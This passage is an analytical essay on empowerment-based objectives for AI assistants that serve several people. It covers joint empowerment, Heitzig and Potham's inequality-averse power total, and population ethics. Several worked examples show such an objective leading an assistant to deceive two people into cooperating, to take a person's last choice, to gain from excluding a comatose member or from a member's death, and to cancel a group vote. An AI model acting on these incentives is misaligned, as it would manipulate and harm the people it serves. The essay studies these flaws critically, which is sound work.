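The simplest remedy is to put the bystander's power into the objective. Designers had tried similar things before, as when Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, added other agents' expected future rewards to an AI's own. Yang and colleagues tested joint empowerment in their first version, using

E_joint = I(A_U; S_U | s) + I(A_B; S_B | s),

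where the first term is the user's effective empowerment and the second is the bystander's. The calculation assumes that both people move at random.

They expected this not to solve the problem, but it worked better than they had predicted when they tested it in the 106 variations of the first grid in which the bystander had lost power. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these variations and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell, both by statistically significant amounts.

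Joint empowerment mainly prevented losses for the bystander, who gained little beyond that. In the layouts where it helped, the bystander ended up with about 2% more empowerment than with a random assistant. In the others, the bystander had about 0.6% less, a difference that could be chance. The paper's main text says it helped in 52% of layouts, which would be 55, but an appendix counts 51 layouts with an increase and 55 in which the bystander still lost some power, so it is safer to say "about half".

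These results use a different test from the one in the revised paper. The first version compared each person's average empowerment in the first five rounds of training with their average in the last five. It counted a layout as disempowering if the user's average rose and the bystander's fell. An assistant has learned almost nothing at the start of training, so this roughly compares its later behavior with random behavior, but it is not the same as subtracting one episode's total from another's.

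In the original version of the grid, joint empowerment gave both the user and the bystander more power and more reward than a random assistant did, though the user got less than with an assistant that ignored the bystander.

It isn't clear that the user's empowerment and reward had to fall. In that same grid, the researchers say the assistant could have helped the user equally well by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. That option takes nothing from the bystander, so an assistant that maximized the sum perfectly should have found it. Either helping both people was harder than it looks from that one move, or the assistant had not learned the best behavior. The trial doesn't separate these explanations, so we can't tell how much of the user's loss would remain with better training.

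The same researchers had sounded more optimistic earlier in 2025, when their conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), announced extensions of empowerment that would let an assistant empower one person "without harming another." In the first version of the full paper, they instead presented joint empowerment as a trade-off and doubted that it would assist the user effectively. They also doubted that it would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do. A family's robot could learn that about the family, but a hospital's robot would have to learn it about every visitor.

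Maximizing the sum of Ann's and Ben's empowerment can also harm Ben, the bystander. If moving a box would give Ann 2 bits and take 1 bit from Ben, the sum rises by 1 bit, so the assistant moves it. Ben is protected only from losses larger than Ann's gains, unless the designer gives losses extra weight or limits them.

An AI that maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment also directs help to whoever gains more bits from it, as with the single key that was worth more to Ben than to Ann. Counting the bystander can therefore move help from the designated user to a more capable person. The trial did not test this, because the two people had the same abilities.

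## Combining the power of several people

An assistant that serves several people needs a rule for combining their scores into one total. The rule determines whom the assistant helps when it can't help everyone. Rules are easiest to compare for a fixed group, because letting people join or leave raises other problems.

### Adding up bits

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's empowerment in bits, as Yang and colleagues did in their joint empowerment trial. An assistant with this objective helps whoever would gain the most, even if that person already has the most power.

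An assistant that maximizes the sum of people's power in bits helps whoever would gain the most bits. When it can add just one option, it helps the person with the fewest options, because each doubling of a person's options adds one bit, and one more option is a larger proportional increase for someone who has few. But suppose Ben has better tools than Ann, so that the same help doubles his options three times and hers once. Ben then gains three bits and Ann gains one, so the assistant helps Ben every time, no matter how far ahead he gets.

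The plain sum is easier to use in practice because the assistant only has to work out how much power each person would gain, not how much they had to begin with.

### Weighting people by evidence of agency

A designer could multiply each person's bits by a weight before adding them. One suggestion for the weights comes from a discussion related to the forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argues that gaining power is a useful step toward nearly any final goal. A commenter suggested that an AI could serve many people at once by empowering every agent (anything that acts in pursuit of goals) in the world, weighted roughly by the observed evidence that it is an agent. The commenter thought human altruism works in a similar way, and gave the example of children who feel sorry for objects because they imagine them to be agents.

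The suggestion did not include a formula, so whom it favors depends on how a designer fills in the details. Suppose Carla and Dan get the item they want from a six-item menu 60% and 92% of the time, respectively. If the assistant can find out afterward what they wanted, each of Carla's choices gives it an average of 0.67 bits of evidence that she is choosing deliberately rather than at random, and each of Dan's gives it 1.97 bits. If the designer weights each person's power in proportion to these figures, the assistant would rather give Dan 1 bit of power (1 × 1.97) than give Carla 2 bits (2 × 0.67 = 1.34).

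The designer could instead weight each person by the probability that they are an agent. Starting from even odds, ten typical choices would raise the odds to about 100 to 1 for Carla and 850,000 to 1 for Dan. Those odds are probabilities of 99% and almost 100%, so the two weights would be nearly equal. This version would distinguish people from thermostats, but it would still give a lower weight to people the assistant had rarely seen act, such as a patient who can't move or speak.

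Neither version gives Carla extra weight for having less power. The commenter offered the idea only as a promising direction, and there is no known test of it.

### A total that favors people with little power

Heitzig and Potham worry most about people losing power, so they want a total that gives more weight to those who have little. Their rule is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all the people, I is each person's goal-attainment power in bits, and ξ is a positive number that sets the degree of inequality aversion.

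The term 2^(−ξI) works as a penalty for lack of power. It equals 1 for someone with 0 bits of power. With ξ = 1, it halves with every additional bit, so someone who can choose among *k* guaranteed outcomes has a penalty of 1/*k*. The assistant tries to minimize the sum of the penalties. The logarithm converts that sum into bits, and the minus sign makes a higher P better.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions on how a total should behave:

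- *Individualism:* the total depends only on how much power each person has.
- *Anonymity:* it makes no difference which person has which amount.
- *Monotonicity:* the total goes up, without jumps, whenever anyone's power goes up.
- *Independence:* people who have the same power under two options don't affect which option ranks higher.
- *Disempowerment focus:* adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change the total.
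- *Delay invariance:* discounting everyone's goals by the same factor doesn't change which option ranks higher.
- *Inequality aversion:* moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, provided the first person doesn't end up with less than the second.
- *Limited trade-off:* some losses are so bad that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.
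- *Additivity for one person:* if a single person faces two unrelated situations, the total is the sum of the totals for each.

The first four conditions imply that the rule applies the same increasing function to each person's score and adds the results. Delay invariance then leaves only three kinds of function, because a common discount subtracts the same number of bits from everyone and only these three keep the same rankings after such a shift. The first is a straight line, which gives the plain sum. The second is a growing exponential, which gives the most weight to the most powerful people. The third is −2^(−ξI), which rises quickly at first and then levels off.

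Heitzig and Potham select the third kind using either inequality aversion or limited trade-off. The remaining condition, additivity for one person, determines the logarithm outside the sum.

Disempowerment focus rules out the first two kinds by itself, because with a straight line or a growing exponential, adding a person with unlimited power would make the total infinite. Although no such person could exist, the condition implies that extra power adds less and less to the total as someone gets more of it. A defender of the plain sum would have to reject this condition, along with inequality aversion and limited trade-off, but the plain sum satisfies all the others.

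The larger ξ is, the more strongly the rule favors people with little power. When ξ is close to 0, the rule ranks options almost as the plain sum does. When ξ is very large, the ranking depends almost entirely on the person with the least power.

The two researchers' 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, used −(Σ 2^(−ξI))^η, with η greater than 1. For the same ξ, this equals −2^(−ηP), so it ranks options at any one moment exactly as P does. The researchers adopted the penalty because economists commonly use functions of that shape, and they set ξ to 1. The 2026 paper derives the shape from the conditions above, leaves ξ open, expresses the total in bits, and adds a separate parameter for aversion to uncertainty about the future.

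### One choice under both rules

Suppose Ann has 1 bit and Ben has 4. The assistant can either add 1 bit to Ann's power or 3 bits to Ben's.

| | Ann | Ben | Plain sum | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 bit | 4 bits | 5 | 0.83 |
| Help for Ann | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 | 1.68 |
| Help for Ben | 1 bit | 7 bits | 8 | 0.98 |

An assistant that maximizes the plain sum helps Ben, and one that maximizes P helps Ann. Ann's penalty is 1/2 and Ben's is only 1/16, so helping him can raise P only a little. Even unlimited power for Ben would raise P only to 1. Giving Ann 0.17 bits of extra power would raise P as much as giving Ben 3 bits. If ξ were below about 0.41, an assistant maximizing P would help Ben too.

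The assistant wouldn't help Ann every time, because Heitzig and Potham want it to maximize only "softly." It usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes takes others, which limits the damage if the measure of power is wrong. In their 2025 experiment, they set the parameter that controls this, β_r, to 5. If P alone determined the value of each action, this assistant would help Ann about 92% of the time.

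Heitzig and Potham also give an example with people who have many options. With ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has 20 is acceptable if it gives at least two more options to another person with 20, or at least five more to a person with 40. Under the plain sum, three more options for the person with 40 would be enough.

The priority becomes extreme when people's power is further apart. With ξ = 1, giving 0.01 bits to someone who has none reduces the sum of penalties by 0.007, while giving unlimited power to someone with 8 bits reduces it by only 0.004. The assistant would therefore choose this tiny improvement for the first person over any improvement for the second.

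### People who are easier to empower

The inequality-averse rule greatly reduces the advantage of people who gain more from the same help. Suppose the assistant divides four units of a resource between Ann and Ben, who otherwise have no power. Each unit gives Ann 1 bit of power and Ben 3 bits. The plain sum is highest when Ben gets everything, which leaves him with 12 bits and Ann with none. With ξ = 1, P is highest when Ann gets about 2.6 units and Ben gets about 1.4, which gives her about 2.6 bits and him about 4.2.

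Ann gets most of the resource because she is harder to empower, but Ben still ends up with more power. The difference in their power is log₂ 3 / ξ, or 1.6 bits when ξ = 1. It would stay at 1.6 bits if the assistant had forty units to divide, but would grow to 120 bits under the plain sum.

Carla and Dan's menus give a less dramatic result, because Carla makes more mistakes as her menu gets longer. With twelve items to divide, the plain sum is highest when she gets three and he gets nine, whereas P with ξ = 1 is highest when she gets five and he gets seven. Her power rises from 0.9 to 1.1 bits, and his falls from 2.8 to 2.5. A larger ξ would raise her share to six items but no further, because a seventh would slightly reduce her power.

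Inequality aversion doesn't help the person who is harder to empower if both people start with equal power and the assistant can't divide what it has to give. Ann and Ben each have 0 bits in their locked rooms, and the single key would give Ann 2 bits or Ben 3. With ξ = 1, the penalties add up to 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 if Ann gets the key and 1 + 1/8 = 1.125 if Ben does, so the assistant still gives it to Ben.

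Changing ξ makes no difference here. One person will have 0 bits whatever the assistant does, and the other will have either 2 or 3. Anonymity means the total can't depend on who has nothing, and monotonicity means 3 bits are better than 2. Any rule that satisfies both conditions gives the key to the person who can do more with it.

Under P, the assistant has no reason to let Ann and Ben take turns with the key. Heitzig and Potham combine the people's scores at each moment before combining the moments, and the total at every moment is higher when Ben has the key. They also describe the reverse order, in which the assistant first works out each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the people. Suppose it does this for two equally important periods, with ξ = 2 and the parameters for time and uncertainty both set to 1. The sum of penalties is 4.06 if Ben has the key throughout and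 2.83 if he and Ann have it for one period each, so the assistant makes them take turns.

The choice of order determines whether Ann ever leaves her room. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the first order mostly for pragmatic reasons. It gives a measure of everyone's present power, which can be used to study the balance between generations or between humans and AI. It is also easier to use as a reward for an AI that learns by trial and error.

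### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham want their rule to protect a person's last bit of choice, a single decision between two certain outcomes. The protection they prove is limited by the number of other people who stand to gain.

Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power and ξ = 1, so that each person's penalty is 1/2. If the assistant takes away Ann's last choice, her penalty rises by 1/2, to 1. Ben's penalty would fall by that much only if his power became infinite, so no gain to Ben alone can justify taking Ann's choice.

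Gains for two other people can justify increasing Ann's penalty. If Ben and Carla each rise from 1 bit to more than 2 bits of power, each of their penalties falls from 1/2 to less than 1/4. Together, their penalties fall by more than 1/2, which outweighs the increase in Ann's.

Corollary 4.1 in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper gives the general condition. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gains to *n* others can make up for one person's last choice when *n* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Turned around, protection against *n* others requires

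ξ ≥ log₂(n + 1).

That comes to 2 for three others and about 6.7 for a hundred. For 8 billion, it is about 33.

Such a high value would make the assistant devote itself almost entirely to the people with the least power. With ξ = 33, the penalty for one person with 1 bit is larger than the combined penalties for 8 billion people with 2 bits each. The assistant would prefer a modest improvement for that one person to any improvement for all the others. Small measurement errors would also matter a great deal, because underestimating someone's power by 0.1 bits would make their penalty about ten times as large.

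The required value of ξ falls when the other people already have a lot of power, because their penalties can shrink less. If everyone else has 10 bits, ξ = 1 protects Ann's last choice against the combined gains of 512 people, and about 3.3 is enough for 8 billion. If the others have less power than Ann, she gets less protection. With ξ = 1, raising one person from half a bit to more than about 2.3 bits could justify taking Ann's last choice.

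Even where the protection holds, it can be too weak to affect what a softly maximizing assistant does. Suppose Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, and taking Ann's choice would raise Ben to 10 bits. With ξ = 1, P is 0 if the assistant leaves them alone and −0.001 if it takes her choice. The rule ranks the two actions correctly, but they are so close that with β_r = 5 the assistant would take Ann's last choice almost half the time. With ξ = 2, the difference is 1 bit, and it would take her choice about 3% of the time. These figures are calculated from the formulas, assuming that P alone determines the value of each action. The value Heitzig and Potham used in 2025, ξ = 1, therefore seems too low to protect anyone's last choice reliably.

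Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their conditions may seem extreme, especially the strength of the inequality aversion. They defend this strength by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that some decisions should be left to the individual no matter how much others would gain. A rule with a fixed ξ only approximates such a right, because a large enough group can always override the individual.

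### When resources bring growing returns

Heitzig and Potham also conclude that an assistant dividing a resource between two people who would use it equally well generally prefers an equal split. This holds if each unit of the resource adds no more bits than the one before. Money might add bits at a constant rate if each payment hires someone to settle one yes-or-no question as the payer wishes, which is worth 1 bit.

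If each unit of a resource adds more bits than the one before, the assistant may concentrate the resource on one person. Suppose *m* units give someone m² bits, so doubling the units quadruples the bits. Language lessons might work a little like this, since the first few are enough to order coffee and later ones open up jobs. The table shows the results with ξ = 1.

| Units available | Division | Power of each person | Plain sum | P |
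|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Equal | 0.25 and 0.25 bits | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| One | All to one person | 1 and 0 bits | 1 | −0.58 |
| Two | Equal | 1 and 1 bits | 2 | 0 |
| Two | All to one person | 4 and 0 bits | 4 | −0.09 |

With one unit, P is highest when one person gets it all, because half a unit is worth so little that splitting it would leave both people with almost no power. With two units, an equal split gives each person a whole bit, which matters more than the third and fourth bits that one person would gain by having everything. The equal split becomes the better choice at just under 1.9 units. Under the plain sum, the assistant would give everything to one person however much there was.

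A higher ξ makes equal division best with smaller amounts. Once ξ is above about 3.5, the assistant splits even a single unit equally.

The supplement to *Model-Based Soft Maximization* includes the case of one unit and a variation in which having very little of the resource is especially bad. In that variation, the best division gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other. The supplement also describes a more detailed model in which the world has many features that are set at random unless someone spends resources to control them. Each person's goals require some of these features to be a particular way. An equal split was best in this model, even though returns increased over part of the range.

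Growing returns could therefore produce inequality between two people with the same abilities. The rule doesn't determine which of them gets the resource, so the assistant could choose at random. But if one of them already had slightly more of it, the next unit would be worth more bits to that person, so a small head start could determine who gets the rest.

### Comparing how much power people have

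Maximizing P requires knowing how much power people have, as well as how much they would gain. This makes P more sensitive than the plain sum to mistakes in the individual scores. For example, listing all of Dan's goals five times as finely as Carla's doesn't change whom the assistant helps under the plain sum, but under P with ξ = 1 it reduces Dan's penalty to a fifth of what it should be, and the assistant neglects him.

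A person who wanted more help could exploit this by appearing to have less power. Ben might hide one of his tools or keep quiet about friends who would open the door for him. Under P, this could get him more help even if the help would add the same number of bits either way, whereas under the plain sum it would work only if it made the assistant's help look more useful.

Individual scores can also leave out what people can do together. If neither Ann nor Ben can carry a piano alone, a goal that requires moving it may add little to either one's power. Heitzig and Potham mention that the total could include the collective power of groups, but they don't develop the idea. They also leave the question of how much power people have over one another for later. However, they expect an assistant to be reluctant to give someone the means to harm others, because inequality aversion makes the victims'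 losses count heavily.

### Taking from some people to help others

The inequality-averse rule permits the assistant to take power from one person and give it to another. If Ann has 1 bit and Ben has 4, P goes up even if the assistant takes as much as 2.3 bits from Ben to give Ann 1. Taking power from Ben has the same effect on the total as never giving it to him. The plain sum also permits redistribution, but it goes up only when one person gains more bits than the other loses.

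Heitzig and Potham say their objective would probably redistribute power between humans. They compare this to what can happen when a government maximizes welfare, and they are unsure whether it is undesirable, because the redistribution happens only when it increases total power as they measure it. This reason holds only if their total correctly weighs one person's loss against another's gain. Someone who thought Ben had a claim to keep what he already has would deny that it does.

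The assistant might also make people more equal by misleading them. The 2025 supplement describes two people, each with one goal, who must decide whether to cooperate or hold out. If only one holds out, that person is certain to reach their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If both cooperate, each has a three-in-four chance, and if both hold out, each has a one-in-six chance. When they know what to expect from each other, one holds out and the other cooperates. But if the assistant leads each to believe that the other will hold out, both cooperate.

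With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is −3.3 when the two people's beliefs are correct and −1.8 when the assistant deceives them. The plain sum also favors deception, at −1.7 compared with −3.2 for the truth. If cooperation gives each person only a 55% chance, the plain sum favors the truth, but P still favors deception because deception makes the two people's chances equal. For their original example, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the larger total from mutual cooperation might justify the manipulation. The penalty they propose for spreading false beliefs would need to be larger when the assistant is more averse to inequality.

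### One simulated person

The 2025 paper tested its objective in a small simulated grid with a robot and a single human. The human wanted to reach a green square but could not open the locked door in the way. The robot wasn't told which square the human wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In training, the program first learned how the human would try to reach each square. The robot then learned by trial and error which of its own actions increased the human's power.

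Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points. Each time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside so the human could get through. This is good evidence that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without anyone rewarding the separate steps.

The experiment included only one person, so it provides no evidence about whether a robot would learn to divide its help among people as the rule intends. It set ξ, the parameter for aversion to inequality between people, to 1. With one person, the 2025 formula reduces to −2^(−ξηI), where η is the parameter for inequality over time. Changing ξ could therefore still alter how the robot trades off that person's power at different moments.

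In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper with methods for larger environments and empirical tests. It appears not to have come out by early December 2026, and there are no known results for the rule with several people. The closest follow-up is the November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig. Its theorems and simulations all concern one person, and it presents them as a starting point for work on several people.

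Those simulations give a reason for caution about combining scores. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, and scored every situation by channel capacity and by how much the outcome would reveal about the person's goal. The two scores agreed on the best situation in only 58% of the environments. They also used goal-attainment power to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the second score, and that minimum agreed with the score itself on the best situation in 42%. Even an assistant serving only one person could therefore make different decisions depending on the measure it used.

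## Deciding who is counted

The rules for combining people's power assume a fixed group. If an assistant can influence who belongs to the group, it may be able to raise its score by changing the membership instead of helping anyone.

Suppose an assistant counts everyone who has an account with it. Ann has 1 bit of power, and Ben and Dan have 4 bits each. The table compares the plain sum, the average, and Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total P with ξ = 1.

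| What happens | Plain sum | Average | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 9 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Ann closes her account | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ann keeps her account but loses all her power | 8 | 2.67 | −0.17 |
| Eva joins with 2 bits | 11 | 2.75 | 0.19 |

An assistant that maximizes P gains 2.32 bits when Ann leaves. Ann has the most weight in P while she is a member, which is also why P rises most when she leaves. If Ben left instead, P would rise only to 0.83. If all three left, the penalties would add up to zero and P would be infinite.

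The average also goes up when Ann leaves, but only because she has less power than the average member. The plain sum goes down by her 1 bit, so an assistant maximizing it would push her out only if doing so gave the others more than 1 bit in total. That assistant would also try to sign up anyone with a positive score.

These results follow from the formulas, and no experiment has tested them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham say only that problems with population ethics, and with identifying who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large settings, and that any other approach to alignment might face them too. But the problem with P can arise with just three accounts, and the plain sum does not have it.

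### Why every new member lowers P

This results from the condition that adding a person with unlimited power must not change the total. Without that condition, each person in Heitzig and Potham's proof contributes −(2^(−ξI) + b) to the sum, where *b* is a constant. In a fixed group, *b* changes every option's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which option ranks highest.

The condition about unlimited power forces *b* to be zero. Each person then contributes −2^(−ξI), which is negative but approaches zero as their power grows, so everyone with finite power lowers the total. An absent person and an all-powerful person both contribute nothing, so P would rise to exactly 3 if Ann left or became all-powerful.

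When the group is fixed, inequality aversion already gives its most powerful members almost no weight, so a designer could change *b* without affecting how the assistant ranks ways of helping the group's members.

### What population ethics suggests

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its standard theories concern well-being, so their conclusions do not directly apply to power. A life with zero well-being is neither worth living nor not worth living, but someone with zero bits of power could still be content.

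The mathematics does carry over. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, defend rules that add up

g(u) − g(α)

for every person. Here *u* is the person's lifetime well-being, and *g* can be chosen to give more weight to people who are badly off. The number α is the critical level, at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If *g* is −2^(−ξu), with power in place of well-being, then P ranks outcomes as this rule would with an infinitely high critical level.

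At the other extreme, a critical level of zero gives the total view, on which every life worth living makes the world better. *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016) discusses the best-known objection to this view, which is that for any population whose members all have a very high quality of life, it implies that some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

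With ξ = 1 and a critical level of zero for power, each person contributes 1 − 2^(−I), which can never exceed 1. Forty-five people with a tenth of a bit of power each would then outrank three people with unlimited power. Inequality aversion makes this worse, because extra power for a few people soon adds little. An assistant could act on this without influencing births, by opening more accounts.

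A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion but leads to the sadistic conclusion, that adding a few people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living but below the critical level. Parfit thinks the name is unfair but cannot see how the view could be true. P has a similar fault. Adding one person with no power adds 1 to the sum of penalties, and adding three people with 1 bit of power each adds 1.5, so an assistant forced to choose would add the powerless person.

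Parfit also describes a neutral version, in which lives between zero and the critical level have no value either way. If the critical level were 2 bits, an assistant using this version would have no reason to exclude a newcomer with less than 2 bits, or to raise that newcomer from 0.1 bits to 1.9.

The average view has few defenders. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, point out that it would favor adding a million people in agony to a world with one person in slightly worse agony. Likewise, averaging power would favor adding a million prisoners with 0.1 bits each to a world containing one prisoner with none. A designer might still try averaging the penalties in P before taking the logarithm. The score would then be 2.26 bits with Ann and 4 without her, so the assistant would still score higher if she left.

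*Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) leaves some outcomes unranked. To compare groups of different sizes, it subtracts the critical level from each person's well-being and adds up the results. One group is better only if its total is ahead by a large enough margin. Measured in bits instead of well-being, with a critical level of 2, the group scores 3 with Ann and 4 without her. If the margin had to be at least 2, neither outcome would be better, and the assistant would have no reason to push her out.

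But if the threshold stays at 2 no matter how many people leave, the departure of three people like Ann would count as an improvement. A threshold of 2 for each person who leaves or joins prevents this. A newcomer would then improve the total only if they had at least 4 bits. The designer would also have to tell the assistant what to do when its options are unranked, such as leave the membership unchanged.

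### Three repairs

A designer could write a fixed list of people before the assistant starts work. The designer could instead let newcomers join but keep counting people after they die, with a score of zero. A third repair is to subtract a baseline, called a critical level, for each person. The table applies these repairs to the same group with ξ = 1, except that Ann now dies instead of closing her account.

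| Rule | Before | Ann dies | Eva arrives with 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, counting only current members | 0.68 | 3 | 0.19 |
| P, fixed list of Ann, Ben and Dan | 0.68 | −0.17 | 0.68 |
| P, open list with the dead at zero | 0.68 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Baseline of 0 bits, current members | 2.38 | 1.88 | 3.13 |
| Baseline of 2 bits, current members | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Baseline of 2 bits, with the dead at zero | 0.13 | −0.38 | 0.13 |

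The baseline scores are not in bits, so they are comparable only within a row. Each score is the sum of 2^(−baseline) − 2^(−I) across people. This sum can be zero or negative, so taking a logarithm cannot always convert it back to bits.

With the fixed list, the assistant no longer gains from Ann's death, but Eva becomes a bystander. If the assistant took both of Eva's bits and this gave Ann just one more, P would rise from 0.68 to 1.42. The list also has to specify a score for members who die. If they dropped out of the calculation, the assistant would again gain from Ann's death.

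Keeping the dead in the count with a value of zero protects Ann, but it gives the assistant more reason to prevent births, because a new person lowers P while alive and lowers it further, permanently, after death.

The number of dead people on the list also grows over time. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derive critical-level rules partly from the condition that a ranking should not depend on the well-being of people who have already died. P satisfies a similar condition, because a fixed penalty for each dead person doesn't change which option is best for the living. But the penalty shrinks the differences between options, and those differences affect the choices of an assistant that uses soft maximization. Raising Ann from 1 bit to 2 normally adds 0.74 bits to P, but with 100 dead people on the list it adds only 0.004. If P alone determined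 the value of each action, an assistant with β_r = 5 would choose to help her about 93% of the time in the first case and barely more than half the time in the second.

Blackorby and colleagues deal with death by scoring whole lives. In their example, each person's score is their lifetime well-being minus a critical level of 2. One person has a lifetime well-being of 4 and another has 1, so the total is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If ending the second person's life early would reduce their lifetime well-being to 0, the total would fall to 0. If that person had never existed, the total would be 2. The rule therefore counts against creating the second person but gives no reason to kill them.

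Heitzig and Potham's alternative order of calculation, which finds each person's lifetime power before combining the results across people, could do the same job if the designer handles death correctly. Their lifetime formula adds up a penalty for each period, so if the sum stops when Ann dies, an early death raises her calculated power. Suppose she has 1 bit in every period, the discount factor is 0.9, and the parameters for time and uncertainty are both 1. Her lifetime power is −2.3 bits if she lives indefinitely and 1 bit if she dies after one period. Counting the periods after her death at zero bits lowers the figure for early death to −3.2 bits, so dying early counts as a loss.

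A baseline alone gives mixed results. With a baseline of 0 bits, the assistant's score falls when Ann dies, but the assistant has a reason to recruit as many people as it can. With a baseline of 2 bits, its score rises when she dies because she is below the baseline. Also counting the dead, at zero bits, removes that gain and leaves the assistant indifferent to Eva's arrival. In this small example, combining the 2-bit baseline with counting the dead works best if the calculation covers whole lives. Otherwise, Eva would start to count as a loss when she died.

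### Children and people with severe impairments

Suppose Ann is in a coma and the assistant cannot restore her power. Her penalty stays at 1, and P is −0.17. Giving both Ben and Dan unlimited power would raise P by only 0.17 bits, while excluding Ann from the count would raise it by 3.17 bits. The assistant therefore gains most by excluding the people it is least able to help.

This makes the definition of a person important. If the assistant decides who counts by looking for signs of deliberate choice, it can raise its score by deciding that Ann shows none. A minimum level of power would be no better as a test, because a dog that can choose among four rooms has 2 bits, more than a newborn baby. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) similarly notes that it is hard to think of a plausible principle that gives animals less weight without also giving less weight to some humans.

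Ann stays in the count if a fixed list names her or if everyone is counted permanently. If the baseline is 0 bits, she adds nothing to the total, so the assistant is indifferent to whether she stays. If the baseline is 2 bits and people who leave are not protected, the assistant scores higher by excluding her. None of these fixes gives the assistant a reason to keep her comfortable, because comfort doesn't count as power.

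Children have little power but usually gain much more as adults. If someone has 0.5 bits of power for 18 years and 4 bits for the next 60, their lifetime average is 3.2 bits. With a baseline of 2 bits, they would count as a loss throughout childhood under a moment-by-moment rule, but not under a score based on their lifetime average.

Children also get high priority under P because they have little power, which could lead the assistant to offer them too much too soon. Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to weigh the immediate gain from giving people something dangerous against the power they would lose by harming themselves, and to provide it only if harm is very unlikely. But for a toddler who chooses at random, their menu formula recommends offering only one item, which is the opposite extreme. With 54 items, the toddler's penalty would be 54 times that of someone with no choice.

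### People who do not exist yet

A fixed list of people alive today gives no weight to anyone born later. It resembles a person-affecting view in philosophy, which Chappell and colleagues summarize with Jan Narveson's slogan about being in favor of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. An assistant with such a list could use up resources that later generations will need, as long as the people on the list didn't lose by it.

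Counting future people is difficult because present choices affect who will exist. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit imagines that Clare can conceive a child now who would have a disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she would have a different child, who would live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, although waiting doesn't benefit the first child, who would then never exist.

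Suppose either child would have 2 bits of power throughout life. A fixed list written beforehand includes neither child, so it gives the assistant no reason to advise Clare to wait. If P includes only current members, the assistant favors conceiving now, because the child who dies at forty lowers the total for fewer years. If the dead are counted at zero, the assistant favors waiting over conceiving now, but favors having no child most. With a baseline of 0 bits, it favors having a child and prefers the longer life. With a baseline of exactly 2 bits, it is indifferent between conceiving now, waiting, and having no child.

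The same problem can involve far more people. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a policy of reducing carbon emissions that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but much better for trillions living two centuries later. The policy would also change which people were born. An assistant that counted only a fixed list of the 8 billion would oppose it.

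A designer could instead list the people who would exist if the assistant did nothing, much like the outside list of role-holders. But even a short conversation can delay a conception and lead to a different child, so after a few generations the list would consist mostly of people who were never born. The designer could avoid this by listing a number of places instead of names, but each place would then work like a role, and the assistant would gain by filling it with someone who is easy to empower.

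Even if the AI counts future people, discounting reduces their weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, power two centuries from now counts 13% as much as power today. Blackorby and colleagues show that the conditions they use for comparing populations over time rule out social discounting.

### Power that only a group has

An assistant that counts individuals can destroy a group's power while raising the score of every member. Suppose a tenants' association has 101 members who vote yes or no on a new roof. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, each member has about a 54% chance of getting the result they want. If these two results are the only goals and ζ = 2, each member's goal-attainment power is log₂(2 × 0.54²), or about −0.78 bits.

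If the assistant canceled the vote and imposed one result, that result would be certain and the other impossible, so each member would have log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. This would raise the plain sum from −79 to 0 and P from −7.4 to −6.7. The score improves even though the members lose their joint ability to decide about the roof, because with ζ = 2, unreliable influence over an uncertain result scores lower than no choice at all. With three voters, each vote has enough influence that keeping the election scores better, but with five or more, canceling it does. These results are calculated from the formula, not observed in an experiment.

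In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest calculating the power of every possible group from goals its members could pursue together, and basing the total on those scores. Ten people form 1,023 possible groups, counting each person alone as a group, and thirty people form more than a billion. A designer would therefore have to choose which groups to include.

Including the association as one extra member would not make the assistant keep the vote. If the assistant imposed a result, the association's power would fall from 1 bit to 0, but the members' combined gain would be much larger. The association would have to count as much as 79 individuals under the plain sum, or 145 under P, to change the outcome. Including groups could also make the plain sum count the same power twice. If Ann and Ben each make a separate choice worth 1 bit, together they can bring about four combinations, worth 2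 bits. Adding the pair to the list would raise the total from 2 bits to 4, although neither could do anything new.

The repairs give the assistant odd incentives toward groups. If the association is on a fixed list, or if the assistant scores dissolved groups as zero, the assistant has a reason to oppose closing the association even when every member wants to. With a baseline of 0 bits, every new committee that can decide something raises the total, so the assistant has a reason to create committees. With a baseline of 2 bits and no score for dissolved groups, the total rises when the association shuts down, because a yes-or-no vote is worth only 1 bit.

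## Limiting and testing an assistant that serves one principal

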